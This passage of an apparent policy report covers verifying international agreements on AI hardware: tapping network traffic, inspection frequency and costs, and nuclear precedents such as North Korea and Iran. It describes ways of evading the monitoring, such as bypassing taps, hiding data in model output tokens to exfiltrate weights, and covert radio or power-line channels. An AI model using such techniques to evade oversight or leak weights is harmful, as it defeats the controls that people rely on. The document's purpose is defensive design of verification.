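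7. At least three separate sets of computers check the data against the fingerprints, repeat the computation and test whether it followed the rules. Each side trusts one set, and a third party trusts another.
8. The computers compare their results. If they agree, they release a short answer that both sides can see. If everything is in order, the answer might contain only the fingerprints that the other side chose.

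If the data is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the operator fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the cause might be a false record or a technical fault, so someone has to investigate. If the sets of computers disagree, they release no result, which also leads to an investigation. A dishonest device could leak information by causing disagreements on purpose, since each one reveals at least a yes or no to the outside world. Cankaya therefore proposes an agreed limit on such faults.

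The isolated computers need to repeat only a sample of the work. Cankaya estimates that the method becomes useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. By the same arithmetic as for chips, if 1% of the records are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Storage shouldn't be an obstacle at the example site. If every pod sent and received at the full 1 Mb/s, the site would record about 17 terabytes a day, or 6.3 petabytes a year. Loading models would add more, but the operator could store each model once and refer to that copy for later loads.

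The parties to a hardware agreement need the whole system only if they want to know what the permitted traffic contained. A sealed counter in each limiter is enough to show how much data passed. A record of the contents would be most useful against a cheat who leaves every limiter in place and trains slowly through all of them.

### Hidden messages in ordinary traffic

The tap design comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). The device would sit between a data centre and the outside world and calculate fingerprints. Network packets also carry spare information, such as arbitrary connection numbers, in which a cheat could hide the results of secret work. The device would replace these numbers with random ones that the two sides had generated together, much as they would draw the pods to inspect. It would also release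 packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them couldn't carry a message.

The largest remaining gap is that the AI's answers can carry hidden data. When a computation is repeated on different equipment, small rounding errors can change which word the model chooses. Inspectors have to tolerate some of these differences, and a cheater can use them to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could send out 40 Mb/s this way, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under three days.

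An interconnect limit would slow this down. If each token takes 17 bits, a pod at the example site can send at most about 59,000 tokens a second at 1 Mb/s. All 800 pods together would then need about 20 days to smuggle out the same model, which is still fast enough to matter. But each pod could send only about 6 kilobits of hidden data a second, so this trick would be almost useless for training a model across several pods.

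Repeating the computation exactly would close the gap. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the software, the exact model, how the model was divided between chips and how many requests the chips processed at once. Other computers could then reproduce the rounding errors, even on different hardware.

### A jointly verified data centre

The checks still have to run on equipment that both sides accept. Besides the special hardware for ordinary data centres, Harack and colleagues propose a separate data centre, which the parties would verify together, to run the checks without revealing the private data to either side. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar facility, with limits on the data that can leave and staff who have little outside contact. They rate it as moderately feasible and one to six years away, partly because it might need new AI chips that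 both sides could trust.

Cankaya thinks it is nearly impossible to make chips that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that are almost undetectable, even with an electron microscope. The three separate sets of computers avoid this problem, since a cheat would have to make all three give the same wrong answer. Fast but untrusted AI chips could do the heavy calculations, as long as a simpler trusted computer withheld the operator's claimed result from them. They would then have to calculate the result because they couldn't copy the claimed one.

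The location of this equipment isn't settled. If every declared site had its own equipment, secret data would never leave the building, but the parties would have to guard 40 rooms. A single shared centre would be easier to guard, but the operator would have to send it sensitive data. A suspicious government seems more likely to accept the 40 rooms, since each might need only three racks. However, even a few bits leaked from one of these rooms could matter, because the other side's computers would work directly on model weights and customers' data.

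### What exists in 2026

Several of the components are already in use elsewhere. In Frankfurt, for example, the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp network traffic. Aarne also points to confidential computing, a feature of existing chips that protects a program while it runs and lets outsiders verify which code is running. Nobody has shown that it can withstand a government with physical access to the chip. The complete system exists only as a design, and the evidence for its parts is uneven:

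| Part | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, used for stock trading and network security |
| Removing hidden messages from packets | A research device based on a programmable switch |
| Complete gateway from the April 2026 paper | A Python simulation running at about 39 Mb/s |
| Exact repetition of a computation | A demonstration on a model with 4 billion parameters |
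| Isolated computers with three sets of hardware | A proposal, with simpler nuclear precedents |

The simulation ran about 2,500 times slower than a single 100 Gb/s connection, but the limit of 1 Mb/s per pod would require much less speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The nuclear precedents measure the radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passes, to keep its design secret. Those systems perform one narrow calculation, while the proposed computers would have to run large AI models.

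Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated computers. These prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 300 checks would take one chip nearly three days, so time is less of a problem than it first appears. But standard proofs of this kind reveal the model's structure, and no one has yet solved how to prove that a computation was repeated exactly, including its rounding errors.

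### Why inspectors must still visit the taps

If someone runs a cable around a tap, the record will still look perfect. A pod could also send data by radio or through its power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and radio jamming could realistically hold such channels below about a kilobit a second, but not eliminate them. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is watching the building but don't specify how.

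The draft system would therefore need to continuously monitor the perimeter, the people entering and leaving, and the cables attached to each tap. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and would send the other side only an alarm. Inspectors would visit occasionally to check a random sample of seals, sensors and splitters, and to confirm who had made each device.

The splitters are the easiest part to check. A simple one is made of fused glass fibres and has no chip that could run hidden software, so inspectors can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to replace so that inspectors can remove one without warning and send it to a laboratory. Even a cheat who has secretly practised an attack on copies of the equipment can't know which splitter the inspectors will take.

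## How often to inspect: cost against secrecy and delay

Covers and sealed records reduce what a visit reveals, but inspectors always learn something they didn't need to know. Visits also cost money and interrupt the site's work. But if visits are too rare, a violation can continue for months. A simple model puts these drawbacks on one scale and gives a best number of visits. Its inputs here are invented, so how the answer changes with them is more useful than the answer itself.

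### What one visit costs

If one inspector needs four hours to check a pod, checking 110 of the example site's 800 pods takes 55 eight-hour days of work, or about three days for a team of 20. With two days of travel for each inspector, the visit takes 100 person-days. At $3,500 per person-day for pay, travel and equipment, staff costs come to $350,000.

The operator also loses computing time. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, within the range that cloud companies have charged for H100s, an idle hour costs $256,000 for the whole site but only $320 for one pod. Closing 110 pods for four hours each costs about $141,000, which brings the total to about $491,000. Shutting down the whole site for two hours would cost more, at $512,000.

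Inspectors should therefore close only the pods they are checking. Staff mustn't open the others during the three days, because a cheat could use that time to remove cables. Repairs to those pods would have to wait, which would cost about $54,000 at the highest failure rate estimated earlier and almost nothing at the lowest.

The estimate for staff may be too low, judging by the cost of nuclear inspections. NEI Magazine reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026. Dividing that budget by the 2023 total gives about €12,000 for each day on site, though the budget also covers laboratories, cameras and analysts in Vienna. At that rate, 60 inspector-days at the example site would cost over €700,000.

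The expected loss from leaked secrets is harder to estimate. If a visit has one chance in 1,000 of revealing something worth $1.5 billion, the expected loss is $1.5 million. But the operator has a reason to exaggerate this loss, so it would be better to offer it a choice, such as accepting one more visit a year or giving up 70 chips, which bring in about $1.5 million a year in rent. An operator that finds the choice difficult therefore puts its expected loss at about $1.5 million per visit.

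### The best number of visits

Let λ be the average number of random visits a year, k the money cost of a visit and s its secrecy cost. Let v be the chance that a violation starts in a given year and L the harm for each day it continues undetected. As before, q is the chance that a visit finds a violation in progress, and the average delay before discovery is 365/(λq) days. The expected yearly cost of one site is then

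C = λ(k + s) + 365vL/(λq).

The first term is the cost of the visits, which rises in proportion to their number. The second is the expected harm from violations, which falls as visits become more frequent. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

(k + s) − 365vL/(λ²q) = 0,

which gives

λ = √(365vL/(q(k + s))).

Suppose k is $0.5 million, s is $1.5 million, v is 1%, L is $50 million and q is 0.95. The best rate is then 9.8 visits a year. If visits revealed no secrets (s = 0), the best rate would be 19.6. The table shows the yearly costs with s at $1.5 million.

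| Visits a year | Average delay | Cost of visits | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 days | $4m | $96m | $100m |
| 5 | 77 days | $10m | $38m | $48m |
| 10 | 38 days | $20m | $19m | $39m |
| 20 | 19 days | $40m | $10m | $50m |
| 40 | 10 days | $80m | $5m | $85m |

The inspected party loses the secrets, while the harm from a violation falls mainly on the other side. A government that ignored its rival's secrets would ask for 20 visits, and the rival, if it considered only its own losses, would prefer none. Ten visits would minimise their combined losses. If a treaty lets each side inspect the other, both have some reason to accept ten, because each bears both kinds of loss.

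### Why rough estimates may be good enough

Because of the square root, the best rate changes proportionally less than the inputs. If the daily harm were four times as large, the best rate would double. If higher staff costs doubled the money cost to $1 million, the best rate would fall only from 9.8 to 8.8 visits.

Making half or twice the best number of visits raises the total cost by only 25%, so an estimate of the harm can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction without raising the cost by more than that. But the estimate could easily be off by much more. If the harm is $5 million a day, the best rate is about three visits a year, and at $500 million a day it is 31. If the parties plan for three visits and the harm is actually $500 million a day, the total cost will be about five times what it needs to be.

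The model also assumes that every undetected day does the same harm. A forbidden training run may do little harm until it finishes and a great deal afterwards. Suppose a run takes T years and does harm H if inspectors don't find it in time. The expected harm is then vH multiplied by the chance of missing the run, e^(−λqT), and the best rate becomes

λ = ln(vHqT/(k + s)) ÷ (qT).

A run of 10^25 FLOP on 20 linked pods takes 113 days. If H is 113 times $50 million, or $5.65 billion, the best rate is about seven visits a year, and inspectors miss 12% of such runs. With 100 linked pods, the run takes 23 days, the best rate is about nine visits a year, and inspectors miss 56% of runs. More visits would catch more runs but would cost more than they saved, so fast runs are a reason to invest in continuous monitoring.

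The logarithm also means that no visits are worthwhile if the yearly chance of a violation is low enough. For the run on 20 pods, the threshold is about 0.12%. A government that thinks a violation is that unlikely has little need for random inspections, but few governments trust a rival that much.

### When leaks accumulate or fade

So far every visit has had the same secrecy cost, but a second visit may reveal either less or more than the first.

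Repeat visits reveal less if inspectors mostly see the same things again. If they draw a new sample of 110 pods each time, they see about 77% of the pods over ten visits, and by the tenth visit they have already seen most of the pods in the sample. If the first visit costs $1.5 million in lost secrets, and the cost of each later visit is proportional to the number of new pods inspectors see, the best rate rises to about 18 visits a year.

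Inspections reveal more if inspectors can combine small observations from different visits. One power reading reveals little, but ten over a year may show when a military customer is busy. If the yearly secrecy cost grows with the square of the number of visits, and ten visits still cost $15 million in total, the best rate falls to about eight visits a year.

Leaks also lose value as equipment becomes obsolete. If an operator replaces its custom servers every two years, what inspectors learned about the old ones soon matters little. But the new servers have secrets of their own, so the first visit after an upgrade risks exposing as much as the very first inspection did. Operators with fast-changing hardware may therefore care more about when inspectors come than about how often.

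Whether long or short visits are better also depends on how secrets leak. If the operator's secrets are exposed as soon as inspectors walk in, each visit should be thorough, and 110 pods is close to the best sample. If secrets leak only from the pods that inspectors open, at about $13,600 per pod, about 26 visits of 25 pods each would cost the site roughly $29 million a year, including the expected harm, compared with $39 million for ten long visits. Each short visit has only a 47% chance of finding 20 rewired pods, but the larger number of visits makes up for this. Operators who cover their corridors and control rooms well should therefore prefer shorter, more frequent visits.

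### Visits also change behaviour

In the model, the chance of a violation is fixed, although inspections are meant to reduce it. If the chance is 1% a year with 10 visits and halves with every five extra visits, the best rate rises from 10 to about 13 visits a year. This is because extra visits prevent some violations as well as shortening others.

Nobody knows how fast the chance of a violation falls as inspections become more frequent. There may be a threshold at which cheating is no longer worthwhile, as in the deterrence calculation for random inspections. Extra visits might then change nothing until one reaches the threshold and prevents almost every violation.

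This effect makes a long record of compliance difficult to interpret. After five years without a violation, the parties may conclude that the site is safe and cut visits from 13 to five, which would save $16 million a year. But if the visits had been deterring the operator, the chance of a violation would rise from about 0.7% to 2%, and the expected harm from about $10 million to $77 million. It would be safer to reduce visits in small steps, or at randomly chosen sites first, and compare the results.

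### What real inspectorates manage

The IAEA, the largest comparable inspectorate, made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reports that similar work in 2024 covered over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so the average location received a little over two visits a year.

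The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the agency plans its visits to states that give its inspectors broad access and about which it has no open concerns. IAEA staff list the routes by which a state could acquire material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near-term if it takes two years or less and long-term if it takes five or more. The agency checks more often and more thoroughly for routes that are shorter or involve more sensitive material. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

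A hardware inspectorate could rank sites in the same way, by how quickly each could complete a forbidden run. Under the cost model, a site that could do four times as much harm per day as another should get twice as many visits, if the other inputs are equal.

The IAEA's funding record is less encouraging. The agency proposed a 2026–2027 budget that would keep pace with prices, but member states agreed only to hold the total at its 2025 level, which cut €51 million from the two-year plan. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that €124.2 million of contributions to the regular budget remained unpaid, nearly a third of that year's assessment. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets. It adds that the regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while new equipment and methods depend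 heavily on voluntary contributions.

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, but many of them work on medicine, farming or reactor safety. Shavit puts the number of inspectors in 2021 at 280. If the number was similar in 2023, each inspector spent about 50 days at nuclear sites that year, on average. Inspectors must also travel, train, prepare and write reports, so a plan that assumes each will spend 200 days a year on site is unrealistic.

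Other inspectorates are smaller. The OPCW inspected about 240 chemical plants a year in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. New START allowed 18 a year.

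Eighteen visits across 40 sites is 0.45 visits per site. In the cost model, with the other inputs unchanged, that rate would be best only if an undetected violation did about $105,000 of harm a day, instead of the assumed $50 million. Infrequent visits made more sense for missiles, which take a long time to build and deploy and are often visible to satellites. Someone cheating with AI chips can start within days of an inspector's departure and finish within weeks.

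The pandemic also showed how much inspections depend on travel. New START visits stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. The IAEA kept working, but its inspectors spent 2,136 extra days in quarantine in 2021, over 14% of their days in the field. This dependence on travel is another reason to have some inspectors live in each country.

### American checks on exported chips

The closest existing practice to an AI hardware inspection is the end-use check, in which an American official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made about 1,500 of these checks in the 2023 financial year, with roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad. That would be about 125 checks per officer, but staff from embassies and from the United States do some of them.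 Only some involve AI chips, because the checks cover all kinds of controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

Some chip exports come with further conditions. In autumn 2024 the department began to offer foreign data centres a general authorisation to import AI chips, in place of a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. In November 2025 the department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the announcement didn't include a schedule of visits. A rule of January 2026 allowed the department to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, if an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips first. This testing confirms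 which chips are being exported, but not where they are a year later.

End-use checks show that governments can get access to foreign data centres when they control something the owner wants. The buyer accepts the loss of secrecy to get the chips. In an agreement between two countries that both make AI chips, neither side would have this leverage, so each would have to offer access to its own sites in return. End-use checks also tend to verify single shipments, whereas a hardware agreement needs repeated visits to the same place.

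### Replacing visits with continuous monitoring

If cameras, seals and meters can find some violations, inspectors don't have to come as often. Suppose that monitoring equipment alone would discover a violation after an average of three months, or at a rate of μ = 4 a year. The average delay with both methods is then 1/(λq + μ) years, and the best rate of visits becomes

λ = (√(365vLq/(k + s)) − μ) ÷ q.

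For the example site, this reduces the best number of visits from 9.8 to 5.6 a year without lengthening the delay. The 4.2 visits saved are worth $8.4 million to the operator and the inspectorate together, so they should be willing to spend up to that much each year on the equipment, including the value of any secrets it reveals.

The formula assumes that monitoring is independent of the visits. If a cheat learns to fool the cameras, the inspectorate is left with 5.6 visits a year and an average delay of 69 days instead of 39, and it won't know that the delay has grown. It should therefore test the equipment regularly, for example by asking the operator to open a pod unannounced and checking whether an alarm follows.

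The IAEA has gone furthest with remote monitoring. By 2022 it had access to about 1,790 data streams from equipment in 32 states, and in 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. Its 2026 list of priorities includes expanding remote data transmission and developing cameras that don't depend on visible light. But the savings in visits were modest at first, at an estimated 277 or so person-days of inspection in 2010. The agency seems to have reduced its work much more through integrated safeguards, under which it carries out fewer routine inspections in states it has no open concerns about.

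Under the INF Treaty, each side could permanently station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. Watching one exit all year was easier than searching a country for new missiles. Guards at the entrances of an AI data centre could do the same for chips, but they would not notice a cable that staff connected inside.

Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, the types of chip and how much power they draw for billing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The review rates these remote records as usable now, though they cover only one provider at a time and miss chips that a company keeps for itself. It also cites software that recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but that test involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tried the software against people who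 disguise their work.

Counters inside the chips could eventually replace more of the visits. H100s already count operations and the data they exchange, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and software can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. An agreement signed now would have to rely on visits for most of that time.

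*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses that technology and inspectors' access can substitute for each other, so more access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes eventually using six largely independent layers, three technical and three based on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes. Each layer, once complete, should be able to verify an agreement alone. But the paper expects that cheats will be able to get around the technical layers until much more research has been done. An inspectorate that cut its visits because the six layers had been proposed would lose a check that already works.

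### Fewer and larger sites

Parties could also reduce the number of sites. Suppose the 40 sites merged into ten, each with 409,600 chips in 3,200 pods, and the overall chance of a violation stayed the same. To keep a 95% chance of finding 20 rewired pods, inspectors would have to check 444 pods per visit, about four times as many as before. If the financial cost of each visit rose fourfold to $2 million and the secrecy cost didn't change, the best programme would have about 148 random visits a year across the ten sites, compared with 392 across the 40. The visits would cost about $520 million instead of $780 million, including the secrecy cost, and the expected harm would fall by the same proportion.

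Scher and Thiergart add that centralising AI chips, for instance through export controls, would reduce how many governments must take part. But a larger site is more dangerous if its owner decides to cheat openly. All 3,200 pods together could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 17 hours, so a site of this size would need resident inspectors. Governments may also hesitate to put so much computing power in ten places that an enemy could attack. Merging sites makes most sense for new buildings, since moving four million chips would be expensive and would give a cheat many chances to divert some in transit.

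### A yearly programme for the 40 sites

A combined programme for the original 40 sites might start with the formula for visits supported by monitoring, which gives 5.6 random visits per site. Rounding up to six makes 240 a year. Each site also needs one long scheduled visit for upkeep. Two major upgrades per site would require 80 short visits, and the quota would allow up to 36 challenge inspections. The sensors would prompt about five more visits.

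The table is based on invented figures. It assumes that a yearly visit takes twice as long as a random one and that inspections after upgrades need small teams. It also assumes that challenge inspections expose secrets worth twice as much as those exposed by random visits, because they may reach military buildings. Monitoring costs $3 million per site and exposes secrets worth another $2 million.

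| Part of the programme | Visits | Inspector-days on site | Money | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random visits | 240 | 14,400 | $120m | $360m |
| Scheduled yearly visits | 40 | 4,800 | $28m | $40m |
| Visits after upgrades | 80 | 1,600 | $8m | $16m |
| Challenge inspections | 36 | 3,240 | $18m | $108m |
| Visits after alarms | 5 | 300 | $2.5m | $7.5m |
| Continuous monitoring | – | – | $120m | $80m |
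| Total | 401 | 24,340 | $296.5m | $611.5m |

With six random visits and monitoring, the average delay before discovery at any one site would be about 38 days. If the monitoring failed completely, the average delay would be 64 days.

The random visits alone would take slightly more days on site than IAEA inspectors spent at nuclear sites worldwide in 2023. If each inspector spent 50 days on site a year, the whole programme would need nearly 490 inspectors. At the IAEA's average cost per day on site, the visits would cost about €300 million rather than the $176.5 million in the table. The programme would therefore be larger than any existing arms control inspectorate, even though it covers only 40 buildings and any sites inspected on challenge.

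Inspection would still be cheap compared with the computing it protects. The 40 sites contain about 4.1 million chips, which would earn roughly $90 billion a year if rented at $2.50 an hour each. The money cost of $296.5 million comes to $72 per chip, or 29 hours' rent. A levy on declared chips could cover it and would grow with the number of chips to inspect. This would protect the inspectorate from the late payments and frozen budgets the IAEA faces. Secrets cost about twice as much as everything else in the table, so better covers and narrower tests would save the parties more than cheaper inspectors would.

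The 240 random visits can be divided unequally. If each of ten sites could do four times as much harm per day as each of the other 30, the square-root rule would give the ten an average of 9.6 visits each and the others 4.8. The visit rate at the other 30 should never drop to zero, because a cheat would move there.

Inspectors can also combine tasks. The IAEA tries to meet several objectives in one visit and takes account of how close facilities are to each other. A random visit to the example site could include the check on a recent upgrade, which would save a second trip. But combining random visits to neighbouring sites is risky, because if inspectors usually went on to the nearest site the next day, its operator would have a day's warning.

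In the first year, the monitoring equipment won't be installed everywhere, and nobody will know how well it works. The parties could therefore begin with ten random visits per site and reduce the number to six only where the equipment has passed its tests. If no site qualified for the reduction during the first year, this would mean 160 more random visits than starting at six, at a cost of $80 million plus $240 million in lost secrets. Operators who wanted fewer visits would have a good reason to help get the equipment working.

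## When an inspection finds a discrepancy or is refused

With about 400 visits a year to 40 sites, inspectors will often find something that doesn't match the baseline. Suppose they check 110 pods on a random visit to the example site. One pod has a broken seal, and the inspectors' reading device detects only 116 chips where the register lists 128. The repair log has no entry for that pod. A technician may have forgotten to log a repair, or the operator may have sold the chips or opened the pod to run a cable out.

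The broken seal is more worrying than the missing chips. Twelve H100s would need 66 years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, but whoever opened the cabinet could have connected the whole pod to other pods. Inspectors should therefore trace the cables before they look for the chips. They should photograph the seal, disconnect the pod from everything outside it, and copy the camera footage before the operator's system overwrites it. At $2.50 per chip-hour, an idle pod costs the operator $7,680 a day, so an honest operator has a reason to help. If the inspectorate's seal was faulty, the inspectorate should reimburse the operator.

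One affected pod in a sample of 110 suggests about seven among the site's 800, and inspectors can't confidently rule out 30. Opening the other 690 would take a team of 20 more than three working weeks. But if checking a seal takes two minutes, the same team could check all 800 pods' seals in under an hour and a half, then open only the pods with damaged seals.

### Four findings

A discrepancy is treated as unexplained at first. Investigators may then trace it to a clerical error or an equipment fault, prove a violation, or fail to explain it. The deadlines below are illustrative, since no hardware agreement has set any.

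| Finding | Evidence in this case | Next step | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | The 12 chips are in the sealed store for failed chips, and their identifiers match | Correct the log and fit a new seal | 2 days | Leader of the inspection team |
| Equipment fault | Heat cracked the seal, and the reading device missed 12 chips that are still in the pod | Replace the faulty equipment and test more from the same batch | 14 days | The inspectorate's laboratory, with an expert from each side |
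| Unexplained discrepancy | Nobody can produce the chips or explain the seal | Keep the pod disconnected, open more pods and interview staff | 14 days, then refer it to the parties | Head of the inspectorate |
| Proven violation | Footage shows managers removing the chips, and inspectors find them in an undeclared building | Apply the penalty in the agreement | 7 days after the evidence is complete | A panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair |

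A clerical error should still go on the site's record, because the operator could have corrected the log before inspectors announced the visit. One forgotten entry is unimportant, but a site with dozens of them needs more visits.

A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 100 linked pods 23 days, which is longer than the fourteen-day wait for the laboratory. The whole site would need only 2.8 days, so inspectors can't wait for the laboratory before they check the other pods for cables.

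### Telling a fault from a deception

Cankaya, whose draft system checks sealed records of network traffic, points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a computer's memory, or software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya warns that the agreement will quickly collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But inspections will deter much less if a cheat can always blame a malfunction.

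Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the equipment beforehand to learn its usual faults and their causes. They should also agree on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage, until investigators can attribute the problem to error or intent. The draft leaves the details of an investigation open, partly because they are political.

The test for seals could simply be to leave a few hundred on working cabinets and count how many break by themselves. Suppose one in 200 breaks each year. With one seal per pod, the example site would have about four accidental breaks a year, so a broken seal alone would be routine. If the reading device also miscounted one pod in 200, both faults would occur by chance in only one pod in 40,000, so two separate equipment faults probably don't explain what the inspectors found. One forgotten repair would explain both the broken seal and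 the missing chips, so investigators should check the store of failed chips first.

If the chips aren't there, the operator would next hand over door records and camera footage. Investigators would then interview the staff on duty, and after that search shipping records and the rest of the building. Each stage exposes more of the operator's business, so investigators should go on to the next only if they still can't account for the chips.

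Some investigations will probably fail to establish who was responsible. Footage may be missing, or the technician may have left the country. Even if investigators know that an employee took the chips, they may not know whether the employee was a thief or was following orders.

An agreement therefore needs a consequence that doesn't depend on intent. For example, the site's limit could fall by ten chips for every chip the operator can't account for. Twelve missing chips would lower the limit by 120, and 120 chips rent for about $2.6 million a year. An honest operator that had been robbed would face the same penalty, which is unfair but would encourage it to guard its chips.

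### Fixing the standard of proof and the penalty in advance

If the parties don't decide how much proof is enough until someone is accused, governments will demand less proof against a rival than against an ally. Even the timing of a report can become political. Under the IAEA's statute, its board "shall" report to the UN Security Council a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. However, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the board has considerable discretion over which violations to report and, evidently, when. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, put off the report three times, and voted for it only in September 2026. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against, and both can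 veto penalties in the Security Council.

A hardware agreement could set a lower standard of proof for milder consequences. "More likely than not" might be enough for extra visits, while a penalty of billions of dollars should require physical evidence that both sides' experts have examined. Penalties should also match the severity of the violation. Wasil and colleagues suggest a weaker response to small-scale chip smuggling than to an unauthorised training run. By that standard, the 12 missing chips would be among the least serious violations, and fast cables between 20 pods would be among the most serious.

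Governments may object that fixed penalties could force them into a confrontation that neither side wants, or drive the accused state out of the agreement. This is a serious objection to the largest penalties. One compromise is to apply the listed penalty unless the panel votes to waive it, so that governments could still be lenient but couldn't avoid imposing a penalty by delaying the decision.

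### North Korea's refusal in 1993

Some inspections can't find a discrepancy because the state won't let inspectors in. North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material in May 1992. By July, the agency's analysis of plutonium and waste didn't fit the country's claim that it had reprocessed reactor fuel only once. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency believed two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre were related to nuclear waste. Officials had briefly visited one in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated it also had an underground level.

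On 9 February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites, a step beyond its routine visits. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from another country. The IAEA answered that military sites weren't exempt and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the list. It also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take their samples.

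North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the IAEA's board found that the country was breaking its safeguards agreement. The board separately found that the agency couldn't verify that nuclear material hadn't gone into weapons.

In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) reports that North Korea then issued visas late for an inspection in August, let the inspectors do only part of their work, and in September demanded that the agency apologise.

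In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept the IAEA from working out the reactor's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). A deal with the United States that October froze the main facilities under IAEA monitoring. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA never managed to verify the list North Korea submitted in 1992.

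An operator with 100 linked pods could complete two runs of 10^25 FLOP in 51 days. Four technicians could then remove the cables in about 12 hours. Erasing the repair log and scrapping the servers before inspectors arrived would be the equivalent of unloading the fuel.

### The clock of up to 24 days in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six other countries and the European Union set deadlines for disputes over undeclared sites. In the text that the UN Security Council (2016) reproduced, the IAEA first tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation. This stage has no deadline. If the explanation isn't good enough, the agency requests access in writing, and the clock starts:

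1. Iran and the IAEA have 14 days to agree on access or on another way to settle the question.
2. If they fail, a Joint Commission of the eight parties has up to seven days to advise on what Iran must do, by consensus or with at least five votes.
3. Iran has three days to do it.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had five votes between them on the commission, so Iran, Russia and China couldn't block a decision. The commission's rules, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required it to meet within three days of a request in such cases. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, argued that a refusal after the commission's decision would itself break the deal.

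The IAEA appears never to have started this clock. It relied instead on its older inspection rights, which had no deadline for such disputes. In June 2020 PBS's *Germany, France, U.K. press Iran to provide atomic site access* reported that Iran had kept inspectors out of two locations for over four months, arguing that the agency had no legal basis to enter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, notes that from July 2019 the agency had seen signs of a clean-up at a location it wanted to visit. On 26 August 2020 Iran agreed to give access to the two sites, in a joint statement that the United States Institute of Peace republished.

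Uranium is hard to clean away completely, and Iran's failure to explain traces of it at undeclared sites led to the finding of non-compliance in 2025. Cables leave no such traces once removed. The 24-day limit would also give 100 linked pods enough time for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes them 23 days. The request for an explanation has no time limit and could add to the delay.

A hardware agreement could keep the same steps but count hours instead of days, with 14 hours to negotiate, seven for a ruling and three to let inspectors in. Technicians would still have time to restore 20 pods, which takes two and a half hours. Inspectors would therefore have to disconnect the suspect pods and watch the exits as soon as they made the request. The five-vote rule wouldn't work in an agreement between only two countries, so a neutral expert would have to break ties.

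### The inspections in Iraq in 2002–2003

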